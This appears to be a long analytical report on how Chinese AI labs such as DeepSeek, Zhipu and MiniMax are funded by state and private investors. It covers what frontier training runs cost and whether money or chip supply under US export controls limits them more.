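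If local incentives are the main obstacle, a central fund that invests directly should be more willing than local funds to back labs. The National AI Fund's record fits this. Its three publicly disclosed direct investments are all in leading model developers, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). They are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. But local incentives can't explain the Big Fund, which is also a central fund and accounts for most of the known funding gap between chips and labs.

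Competition between local governments can help labs. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes more than thirty provincial governments backing rival AI companies, partly to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. It cites a March 2025 Reuters report that put Zhipu's recent state-backed funding at $257 million. That is about a fifth of the 9 billion yuan that the four main independent labs raised in all of 2025. In October 2026, state investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, a developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

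Officials' short postings alone are a poor explanation for the neglect of labs, because a lab can release a new model every few months while a chip factory takes years to build. Local spending rules and the fear of losses probably matter more.

### Adoption before the frontier

The Chinese government may care more about how many companies use AI than about who has the best model. A model six months behind the best is good enough for many factories, particularly if it is free to download. On this view, the labs' low earnings don't matter much as long as their models are cheap and widely available.

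Official targets support this view. The State Council's guidelines for the AI+ campaign, published in August 2025, set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They also call for better basic models but set no comparable target for them. An industry ministry official who spoke about the National AI Fund at the October 2026 press conference also reported there that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI.

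This priority is older than ChatGPT. According to Singer and Sheehan, when the government published its national AI plan in 2017, China's leaders thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

The price war between labs has helped adoption too. Chinese companies and consumers used 536.7 trillion tokens on public clouds in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. Wang argues that the government has tolerated excess competition in AI because it spreads the technology through the rest of the economy, even though it ruins investors' returns.

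However, if adoption were the main reason for the pattern of state investment, companies that apply AI should have received plenty of state money. Private investors supplied most of the money for applications and models, which Rhodium groups together in its breakdown of investment since 2023. The government seems to promote adoption mainly through targets, purchasing and instructions to state-owned companies. A preference for adoption can explain why officials were relaxed about underfunded labs, but not why chips received so much state money.

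Lin notes that the current five-year plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China more technologically self-reliant, which is the more direct reason to fund chips. The two goals would conflict only if Chinese models fell so far behind that cheap access no longer made up for their weaker performance. The government would then have to decide whether it needed a frontier lab of its own.

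### A crowded market

By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Baidu would gain from fewer rivals, but Liang made a similar complaint in the leaked transcript. He said American resources were concentrated in about three companies while China's were spread thinly, and that three or four competitors would be enough.

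Officials who agreed would have had good reason to wait for the weaker companies to fail before investing in the survivors. The National AI Fund's choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot is consistent with this, but Hangzhou's investment in 01.AI is not, since the company is no longer among the leading labs.

Crowding has not usually deterred Chinese officials, though. More than 150 companies entered the humanoid robot business within two years, with money from local robotics funds. About 500 electric car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and tax breaks, and roughly 400 of them later closed. In both industries, the central government had said it wanted more production, and local governments followed. The waste of 2023 may have made officials cautious about labs, but the lack of a similar instruction to fund them probably mattered more.

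### Did the labs want state money?

By most accounts, DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, so the state's absence in its early years was partly the company's own choice. Liang's best-known remark on the subject, that the government would not give him a cent, is easy to misread. According to 界面新闻, he was contrasting DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly. He said Bell Labs did not need to earn money, while DeepSeek was a company and had to survive. Nobody has confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

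The National AI Fund then invested about 0.98 billion yuan in DeepSeek. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liang's remark, because the fund bought shares that it expects to gain value, while he seems to have meant support that would free DeepSeek from having to make money. The fund also invested only a twentieth of what Liang put into the round. His remark is evidence that he didn't expect a subsidy, but not that he had asked for one or would refuse a state investor.

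Founders have reasons to be wary of state investors. State bodies acquired board seats at some large technology companies during the government's campaign against them, which began in 2020. Liang protected himself by leading the first round with his own money, as Jiang and Chen explain, and by denying votes to every outside investor except the National AI Fund. In the second round, even state-owned investors such as China Mobile bought shares through a partnership without voting rights, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). A lab that many investors want can therefore take state money without giving up control, but a weaker one may have to accept worse terms.

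State shareholders might also make foreign customers more suspicious, though foreign governments already distrust Chinese models for other reasons. Lin points out that Beijing has the legal power to make Chinese companies do what it wants, whoever owns them. The US Department of Homeland Security banned federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products in October 2026. At the time, the state's only known direct stake in the company was 0.28% or less, though details of the second round were about to come out.

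Labs' own reluctance to take state money helps explain DeepSeek's early history but not much else. If labs avoided state money for fear of losing foreign customers, those with the most sales abroad should have the least of it. Moonshot earns more than half of its revenue abroad, yet government bodies indirectly own 18.1% of its Beijing business. 凤凰网 reported that a technology fund backed by the national pension reserve joined its shareholders in July. The National AI Fund has also invested.

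### How different is the United States?

The American government also subsidised chips rather than labs. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. The act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for factories and other manufacturing. American officials worried about depending on factories in Taiwan, much as Chinese officials worry about depending on Nvidia. Both governments paid for the part of the supply chain that a foreign crisis could cut off, which is good evidence that the fear of a cutoff mattered in China too.

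China's system of short postings and local spending rules favours buildings over research, but so does the American system, because a member of Congress can point to a factory and its jobs.

American investors were offering OpenAI and Anthropic far more than the US government was likely to, so the labs had little need for a subsidy. Recorded Future, a security research company, concluded in 2025 that government funding for AI was probably larger in China but that private investment was far larger in the US. Chinese labs could rely less on private investors, and the state had become the main source of money for Chinese venture funds. It is normal for a government to subsidise chips, but less usual for one to supply most of a country's venture capital and still leave its leading labs to look for private money.

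The US government may also be moving from funding chips towards funding labs. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and less than a year later it was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other labs.

### State money reaches the labs in 2026

Rhodium predicted in September 2026 that state-led investment would probably stay focused on chips, even if it became more aggressive. DeepSeek completed its second funding round the following month. State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan, compared with 2% of the first round, according to DoNews, citing The Information. That comes to about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), or 29 times what the National AI Fund had paid in June.

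| Date, 2026 | Developer | State-linked investors | Amount (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | StepFun | Shanghai funds, China Life | Part of about 5 |
| June | DeepSeek, first round | National AI Fund | 0.98 |
| Month not public | Moonshot | National AI Fund | Not public |
| September | Kling | National AI Fund | 1.4 |
| October | DeepSeek, second round | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, CITIC Securities, CICC and others | About 28.5 |
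| October | 01.AI | Hangzhou state investors | Less than 1 |

These investments narrow the gap between state funding for chips and for labs. If only the National AI Fund's known direct investments are counted, including Kling, the ratio of the Big Fund's third phase to the state's support for labs falls from 350 to about 145. On the broad definition, which includes state-owned companies and the state's money in venture funds, it falls from about 16 to about 8.

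The change looks even larger in yearly spending. 战投观察 reports that the Big Fund's third phase put 60 billion yuan into the National AI Fund, nearly all of that fund's capital. If the third phase invests its other 284 billion over five years, about as long as each of the first two phases lasted, chip companies will get about 57 billion a year. State investors put at least 31 billion into DeepSeek and Kling in 2026, more than half that amount. But chip companies also get money from banks and local funds, and one unusually large round accounts for nearly all of the labs' total.

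The new investors also have different motives from a policy fund. CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing. China Mobile and China Telecom sell computing power, and a close relationship with DeepSeek could bring them customers. China Life is an insurer that needs returns. All of them invested shortly before the planned listing, when a state-owned investor can most easily defend the decision to its superiors. They might have invested even if the government had no new policy on labs.

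Rhodium's forecast was about investment that follows industrial policy, so DeepSeek's round doesn't disprove it. The National AI Fund will be a better test. According to 战投观察, the fund's publicly known investments came to about 5.4 billion yuan after 21 months, less than a tenth of its capital. They cover about 16 companies, including makers of robots and security software. The fund can operate for 13 years, so it has time to spend the remaining 55 billion yuan ($8 billion). If most of that went to labs, Rhodium would be wrong about the fund, but the money would cover only about half of a round the size of DeepSeek's second.

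Local governments are unlikely to make up the difference. Their venture funds depend on taxes, land sales, and contributions from state-owned companies and banks, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center. Only about 115 new funds a year have appeared since 2019, less than half the earlier rate, as the economy slowed and the rules became stricter.

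Rhodium is probably right about the policy funds for the next few years. Labs are still likely to get more state money than before, mostly from state-owned companies that expect to profit when the labs go public. That money could disappear quickly if the stock market stayed weak.

### What would make Beijing step in?

A fall in the labs' share prices would probably not be enough to make the state fund them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would still have their own model teams, so the failure of one independent lab would not leave China without competitive models. The government might even welcome a few failures or mergers, given its campaign against wasteful competition.

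The Chinese state would have more reason to fund AI labs if a leading one ran out of money and foreign buyers tried to acquire the company or its researchers. Because the government has already told several companies not to accept American capital without approval, it would be under pressure to replace that money.

A second reason for the state to fund labs directly would be if they suddenly fell further behind American models. Singer and Sheehan find that the Chinese government supports technology companies when it feels behind and tightens control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared, it softened its draft rules on generative AI and put more money into chips. It would probably repeat those measures before funding a lab directly. That could change if foreign governments found a way to deny China something besides chips that its labs could not replace, because that kind of dependence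 led the government to fund semiconductors.

Already holding a stake in a struggling company could lead state investors either to put in more money or to pull out. An official who fears blame for a loss may prefer to lend the company more, as Chinese banks often do with weak borrowers. But Boullenois and colleagues found that state investors sometimes ask to exit early when a company gets into trouble. At DeepSeek, state investors have little power to force a decision because nearly all of them lack voting rights.

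A rescue would also cost more than the National AI Fund could pay. DeepSeek alone raised about 156 billion yuan in 2026, nearly three times what the fund appears to have left. The government would need money from state banks, the telecom companies or a new fund. It could limit the cost by lending against data centers, offering cheap computing power, or merging weaker labs into stronger ones.

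## How large a training run can a Chinese lab pay for?

At ordinary rental prices, the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round would pay for more than 50 final training runs, each large enough for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Yet Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that the money would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He seems to be wrong if only the final run is counted, but roughly right once the research a lab has to do beforehand is included.

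### How to estimate the cost

To train a language model, a lab feeds it a huge amount of text, broken into tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token. Two of them produce the prediction, and the other four work out how to change the parameter afterwards. The cost then follows in three steps:

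- Operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Chip-hours = operations ÷ (useful operations per second on one chip × 3,600)
- Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. Most large models now use only a small part of the network for each token, so the number of active parameters can be far below the total.

A chip also runs well below its advertised speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision labs commonly use for training. If it achieves 40% of that, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

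| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | 145 days |
| 800 billion active parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 53 million | $107 million | 111 days |
| 800 billion active parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 333 million | $670 million | 694 days |

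The figure of 16 trillion tokens comes from an old rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Labs now often train on much more text, because extra training improves a model without making it more expensive to run.

The $2 price is a round number. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能* uses prices from a July 2026 survey, $1.86 an hour for Nvidia's GB200 and $2.26 for the B300. These appear to be what the chips cost a cloud company that owns them, so a customer would pay more. But both chips are about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A company that owned GB200s could do the 10²⁶ run for about $52 million if it got the same 40% of their advertised speed.

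Chinese labs can't freely buy those chips, and anyone who rents in a hurry pays extra, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. At $4 an hour, every cost in the table would double.

### DeepSeek V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek V3 is a good test of the formula, because DeepSeek published the necessary numbers when it released the model in December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 2.3 million chip-hours and a cost of $4.6 million. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and, at the same price of $2 per chip-hour, a cost of $5.6 million. The assumed speed was therefore somewhat too high, and real runs may cost about a fifth more than the table shows.

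The $5.6 million figure became famous because comparable American models had reportedly cost over $100 million, but it covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek did not rent the chips, and used the rate of $2 an hour only to put a value on their use.

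V3's training run was also small by current standards. The 20,000 chips in the table could repeat it in six days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations is 30 times as large.

### How large are the best models' final runs?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rare figure for the size of American training runs. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had typically been too high.

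The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the lab's software rewards good answers. A colleague of Kaplan's confirmed this online, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

At $2 an hour, most of these models cost less than $140 million each to train. Anthropic spent 40 times that amount, $5.6 billion, on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Much of that went on serving customers, and final training runs must have been a small part of the total.

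Kaplan's figure applies to most of Anthropic's released models, but there may be exceptions. In a reply on LessWrong, another user pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure also excludes unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three that appear in Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing power it took.

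A Chinese lab would not necessarily match a Claude model by buying as many operations as were used to train it. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If a rival's methods are half as efficient, it needs twice as much computing power for the same result. Anthropic found its methods through research, which also takes a lot of computing power, so a cheap final run can depend on years of expensive experiments.

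### Liang's claim

DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with about 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new funding on computing power, according to investor meeting minutes reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said that the largest models were that size, while the most advanced Chinese ones had tens of billions of active parameters. DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

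In the leaked transcript, Liang also estimated that training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips for such a model. At 40% of their advertised speed, 50,000 GB300s would complete the 100-trillion-token run in about 111 days. That is a normal length for a large run, so Liang probably had a run of roughly this size in mind.

Renting 50,000 chips for 111 days would cost about $300 million, or 4% of the money DeepSeek had raised, at the hourly rate of $2.26 per chip that SemiAnalysis gives for the closely related B300. Even the table's $670 million, which is based on older chips, is only 9%.

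But DeepSeek could not have done this run on the chips it already had. The run would have taken nearly two years, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. In nine months, 20,000 H100s could do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations if DeepSeek used them for nothing else. That is enough to train most Claude models but less than half of what the 100-trillion-token run needs.

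"H-series" is also vague. If Liang meant the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, the same 20,000 chips would have only about a seventh of this computing power, and even the 10²⁶ run would take more than two and a half years.

### Can the transcript be trusted?

The transcript is unconfirmed. Huxiu, which published it in full, warned that names, numbers and wording could be wrong because speech recognition software had produced the text and an AI system had tidied it up. The English versions contain further mistakes, such as a translation quoted in the online discussion *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked* that changes 50 billion yuan to 500 billion.

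The sentence about affordability contains an obvious error even in the Chinese text, which has a verb meaning "call" where Liang must have said something like "train". In the next sentence, which is clearer, Liang says that even if DeepSeek could build such a model, it could not afford to use it.

The meeting was probably real. Yicai saw minutes containing the same claim, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the leaked minutes as genuine. Liang also reportedly decided to pause the next funding round over the leak, which would be strange if the minutes were forged. The minutes could still contain a wrong number, but 50 billion yuan matches the size of the round, and the chip estimates fit a plausible training run. A transcription error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole contradiction.

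### What the rental estimate leaves out

**Higher prices.** Chips were scarce in China, and Liang told investors that he would pay more than the usual price for them. But for the 100-trillion-token run to cost $7.4 billion, an hour on an H100 would have to cost about $22, which is 11 times the price in the table. Scarcity could plausibly double or triple the price, but not multiply it by 11. More likely, DeepSeek could not find enough chips to spend the money on. Liang said that spending even 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an excellent result for his purchasing team.

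**Reinforcement learning.** The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at each task, and chips are less efficient at writing text than at learning from it. If this stage cost as much as the first, the 100-trillion-token run would cost about $1.3 billion in total, still less than a fifth of DeepSeek's funding round.

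**Data.** Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelled data as American labs, because experts charge as much in China as in the US. According to a translation in the newsletter The Low Down, he said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. When an investor asked whether the new funding would help, he replied that the real obstacle was time, and that DeepSeek already had enough money to expand this work as fast as it could. By his account, then, the cost of data is not what made the largest models unaffordable.

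**Buying instead of renting.** DeepSeek builds its own clusters, and Liang wanted to spend as much of the new money as possible on chips. A buyer pays for a chip's whole life in advance, even if a training run needs it for only four months. At $2.26 an hour, owning and operating 50,000 B300s for five years costs about $5 billion, two-thirds of the 50 billion yuan round. If DeepSeek had to pay 50% more than the American price, the same chips would cost the entire round.

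This makes the claim much easier to understand as a statement about cash. But DeepSeek would have the chips after the run and could use them to do research, serve customers and train the next model. Liang suggested spreading the cost of Nvidia chips over five years and that of Huawei chips over at most three. On that basis, the run would still account for only a small part of the purchase price.

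A model with 800 billion active parameters needs about 16 times as much computing power per token as one with 50 billion. At the speed and price in the table, a lab processing a trillion tokens a day for its users would spend about $810 million a year running the larger model, or about $50 million running the smaller one. The real costs would be higher, because chips usually work less efficiently when serving users than when training a model.

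Serving the model could therefore cost more in a year than the final training run did. Paying customers would cover some of it, but not the cost of DeepSeek's free chatbot. One investor at the meeting seems to have understood Liang's remark this way. He said that American labs could train a model with 800 billion active parameters but would struggle to offer it to the public because it was so expensive to run.

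The best explanation is research compute, and it comes from Liang himself. Later in the transcript, he conceded that DeepSeek could train such a large model if it insisted, but said it could not do enough research beforehand. His explanation is consistent with the arithmetic but contradicts a literal reading of his claim about the 50 billion yuan.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters by the end of 2026 or, failing that, in 2027. If DeepSeek used 50 trillion tokens, the final run would cost about $63 million and take 65 days on 20,000 chips. The chips would then be free for experiments during the rest of the year.

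### How much research does a final run need?

A lab might try a dozen ways of mixing its training data on small models, keep the two that work best, and test those again on models ten times as large. Some improvements disappear at the larger size, and finding this out takes computing power too. A lab that skips the tests risks spending $670 million on a model that is worse than a smaller one.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI put a tenth of its research and training compute into final runs in 2024. If DeepSeek had done the same, a final run of $670 million would have required a total research and training compute budget of about $6.7 billion. That is nearly all of the $7.4 billion it had raised, and it excludes salaries, data and the cost of serving users. By this measure, Liang's claim was close to the truth.

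The share of compute that goes to final runs is uncertain, and the budget required depends heavily on it. If DeepSeek could use 40% of its compute for final runs, it would need only $1.7 billion. A lab that follows others might reach that share, because it can read their papers, study their open models and avoid some of their failed experiments. OpenAI's budget also paid for several models and for basic research that contributed to none of them.

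But copying seems to save the followers less than one might expect, since experiments still use most of the research compute at MiniMax and Zhipu. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs can copy too, especially from labs that publish their models. So the savings don't all go to the labs with the least computing power.

Even very rich labs have to make this trade-off. At the prices in the table, a run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion, which OpenAI could easily pay. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that the run would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000. A researcher at Epoch AI said that using around half of OpenAI's chips for three months on a single run would be "pretty irresponsible". The company needed those chips to answer users' questions and test new ideas.

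### What do Chinese labs spend on research?

Zhipu and MiniMax are the only independent Chinese frontier labs whose research budgets are public. Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan ($315 million) on research and development in 2024, according to China Innovation Watch. It spent about $160 million on computing for research in the first half of 2025.

That $160 million would rent enough H100s for about 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. In six months, Zhipu could therefore have paid for one run as large as the upper limit for most Claude models, but would have had no compute left for experiments. If it used a tenth of its research compute for final runs, as OpenAI did, it could afford about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations for them in a full year, enough for seven runs the size of DeepSeek V3 or a quarter of one 10²⁶-operation run.

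MiniMax spent $180 million on research and development, including salaries, in the first nine months of 2025. Its cloud bill for the whole year was reportedly over $150 million, though some of that must have paid for serving its apps. Its research spending has since grown to roughly $300 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of $600 million a year. MiniMax could pay for one 10²⁶ run without much difficulty, but the 100-trillion-token run would cost more than its whole research budget.

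American labs have much larger computing budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, about 13 times what Zhipu would have spent on computing that year at its first-half rate. The difference in cost between the two labs' most expensive final training runs may have been much smaller.

DeepSeek has not published its research budget. According to the minutes, Liang believed DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American labs while using about a twentieth of their computing power, and he wanted to cut the gap to three to six months. DeepSeek has since raised about twice as much again, so the largest final run is easier to afford now than when he spoke, provided it can get the chips.

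Labs inside large technology companies have fewer money problems. Alibaba's Qwen division cost about $4.8 billion over two quarters of 2026. A final training run of $670 million would be 14% of that. Alibaba could pay for it, but would have to take the chips from Qwen's users, its cloud customers or other research.

### What $1 billion, $7 billion and $50 billion buy

The table below assumes that a lab spends the whole amount on computing power in one year, at $2 an hour for an H100. The last column shows what the lab could train with a tenth of that computing power if it needed the rest for research. A "large run" trains a model with 800 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens.

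| Budget | H100s rented all year | 10²⁶ runs, with no research | Large runs, with no research | Final runs in a full research program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 57,000 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.7 of a 10²⁶ run |
| $7 billion | 400,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 runs of 10²⁶, or 1 large run |
| $50 billion | 2.9 million | 360 | 75 | 36 runs of 10²⁶, or 7 large runs |

A budget of $1 billion, which is more than MiniMax seems likely to spend on research in 2026, would pay for a large training run. But if a lab with that budget devoted the same share of its computing power to final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, it could not quite afford one model at the upper limit for most Claude models. If it devoted 40%, it could train almost three. A lab with this budget has to decide how much it can learn from others and how many experiments it can skip.

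With $7 billion, about what DeepSeek raised in its first round, a lab could run a full research program and train one very large model. But it would need another $7 billion for the following year, plus money for staff, data and users.

The $50 billion row is close to what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute has to serve customers. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute money on research and training in 2025. If OpenAI did the same, it would have $30 billion for this work, enough for about 22 final runs of 10²⁶ operations or four large ones.

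For DeepSeek, the number of chips may matter more than the amount of money. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year would cost about $350 million. At that price, DeepSeek would need 20 times as many chips as it had when Liang spoke to his investors to spend $7 billion on computing power in one year.

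## Which limits Chinese labs more, money or chips?

Chips have limited DeepSeek and some of China's large technology companies more than money has, because they had money they could not use to get more computing power. For Zhipu and MiniMax, money is probably the tighter limit. Over the next few years, the answer depends mostly on how many AI chips China can make and how strictly the US enforces its export controls.

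### Two positions that overlap

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report on Chinese AI financing, told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than access to chips in the long run, according to Stan. His report points to Chinese companies' low AI revenue and to slowing household consumption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the same newspaper that the companies seem to be on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

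According to the unconfirmed minutes seen by Zhang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that every difference in talent, models and applications results from a difference in computing power. He argued that the talent gap exists mainly because Chinese researchers have had fewer chips to run experiments on.

But Liang wasn't really contradicting Wright. The minutes attribute the shortage of computing power to both restrictions on buying advanced chips and lower investment than in the US. Chan (2026) also named both causes in testimony to a congressional committee in April.

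Anthropic makes a stronger case that chips limit Chinese labs more. It argues that the US and its allies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs. If they loosen the controls, it expects China to be competitive near the frontier. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

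### How each shortage makes the other worse

A shortage of chips makes each yuan buy less computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls. At that markup, a lab with $1 billion gets what $625 million would buy without the controls. One lab can raise more money and outbid the others, but if every lab raises more while supply stays fixed, they mostly push up the price. A lab with few chips also can't serve many customers, so it earns less and looks worse to investors.

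When chips do arrive, labs that are short of money lose out to richer companies. When Nvidia's H200 chips began to reach China in August 2026, the first known buyers were ByteDance and Tencent. An independent lab may be able to rent chips from companies like these, but it then depends on a competitor that needs chips to train its own models.

AI Futures Project also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. With the 60% markup, that would buy less than a sixth as much computing power. Without the markup, it would still buy only a quarter as much, which makes money look like the larger problem. However, low spending doesn't necessarily mean the companies were short of money, since some couldn't find chips to buy.

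### Chip supply in late 2026

The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of the chip to China and began to review them case by case, under its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In July, the official in charge told Congress that exports were still "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

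Part of the reason was that the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

The American licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of the chips must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. The licences therefore make supply look much larger than it is.

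Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Since November 2023, the US has required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, while a frontier lab needs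 tens of thousands.

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Tencent and Alibaba warned within days that the restrictions would slow their AI growth.

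Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how much depends on enforcement. It compares the total AI computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | US lead, 2027 | US lead, 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead, 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
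| Stricter: controls on renting and smuggling, no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times, so about half of the computing power that Chinese companies would otherwise have that year depends on American chips that the US could still deny them. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies.

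### What Huawei can supply

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Its main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh of the B300's. Multiplying the gaps in chip count and power per chip puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

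The think tank CFR reached the same 4% for 2026 by assuming Huawei would make two million chips, and it expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027. Other Chinese companies add to the supply, including Cambricon, which plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Chan.

The chip shortage starts in the factories, because export controls prevent SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits. SMIC has to print each layer in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A large order from DeepSeek can't quickly change that, but years of state investment in chipmaking equipment might.

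Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out the site's power supply. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site probably contains.

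DeepSeek has more trouble finding chips than paying for them. Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting all of Horinger would cost about $1.4 billion a year. The $7.4 billion from DeepSeek's first outside funding round would cover that for about five years.

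DeepSeek is trying to use more of Huawei's chips. According to a summary published with Huxiu's transcript, Huawei had provided 16,000 Ascend 950s so that DeepSeek could adapt its software to them. These would equal about 8,000 H100s, a tenth of Horinger's computing power. Liang said that Huawei's large systems were comparable with Nvidia's in performance and price, that software problems would mostly disappear within a year, and that production capacity was the real constraint.

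The claim about performance probably refers to whole systems, since Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Serving users on Huawei chips frees DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training.

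### Did spending follow the chips?

If chips are the main limit, spending should fall when they become scarce, even at companies with plenty of cash, and rise when supply improves. If money is, spending should follow cash flow and share prices instead.

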